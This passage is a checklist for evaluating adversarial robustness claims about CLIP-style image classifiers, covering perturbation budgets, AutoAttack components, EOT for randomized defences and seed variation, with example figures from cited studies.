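- **The same attack on undefended CLIP.** Accuracy should be close to zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16 at 4/255, it was 0.0% on all eight datasets.
- **Accuracy at increasing budgets.** At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey. If accuracy is still better than always guessing the most common class, the attack is broken.
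- **More steps and restarts**, increased until accuracy stops falling. The step size should be stated, and the steps must be able to reach the edge of the budget.
- **All four AutoAttack components, reported separately.** A lower accuracy under Square than under PGD is a warning even when the combined figure looks good.
- **EOT for any defence with random steps**, with fresh draws and enough samples. Going from one sample to four lowered CLBP's accuracy by four to eight points, so four may still be too few.
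- **Several training seeds, each tested with the full set of attacks.** With TRADES, two runs with identical settings differed by a factor of two under AutoAttack, and PGD ranked them in the wrong order.
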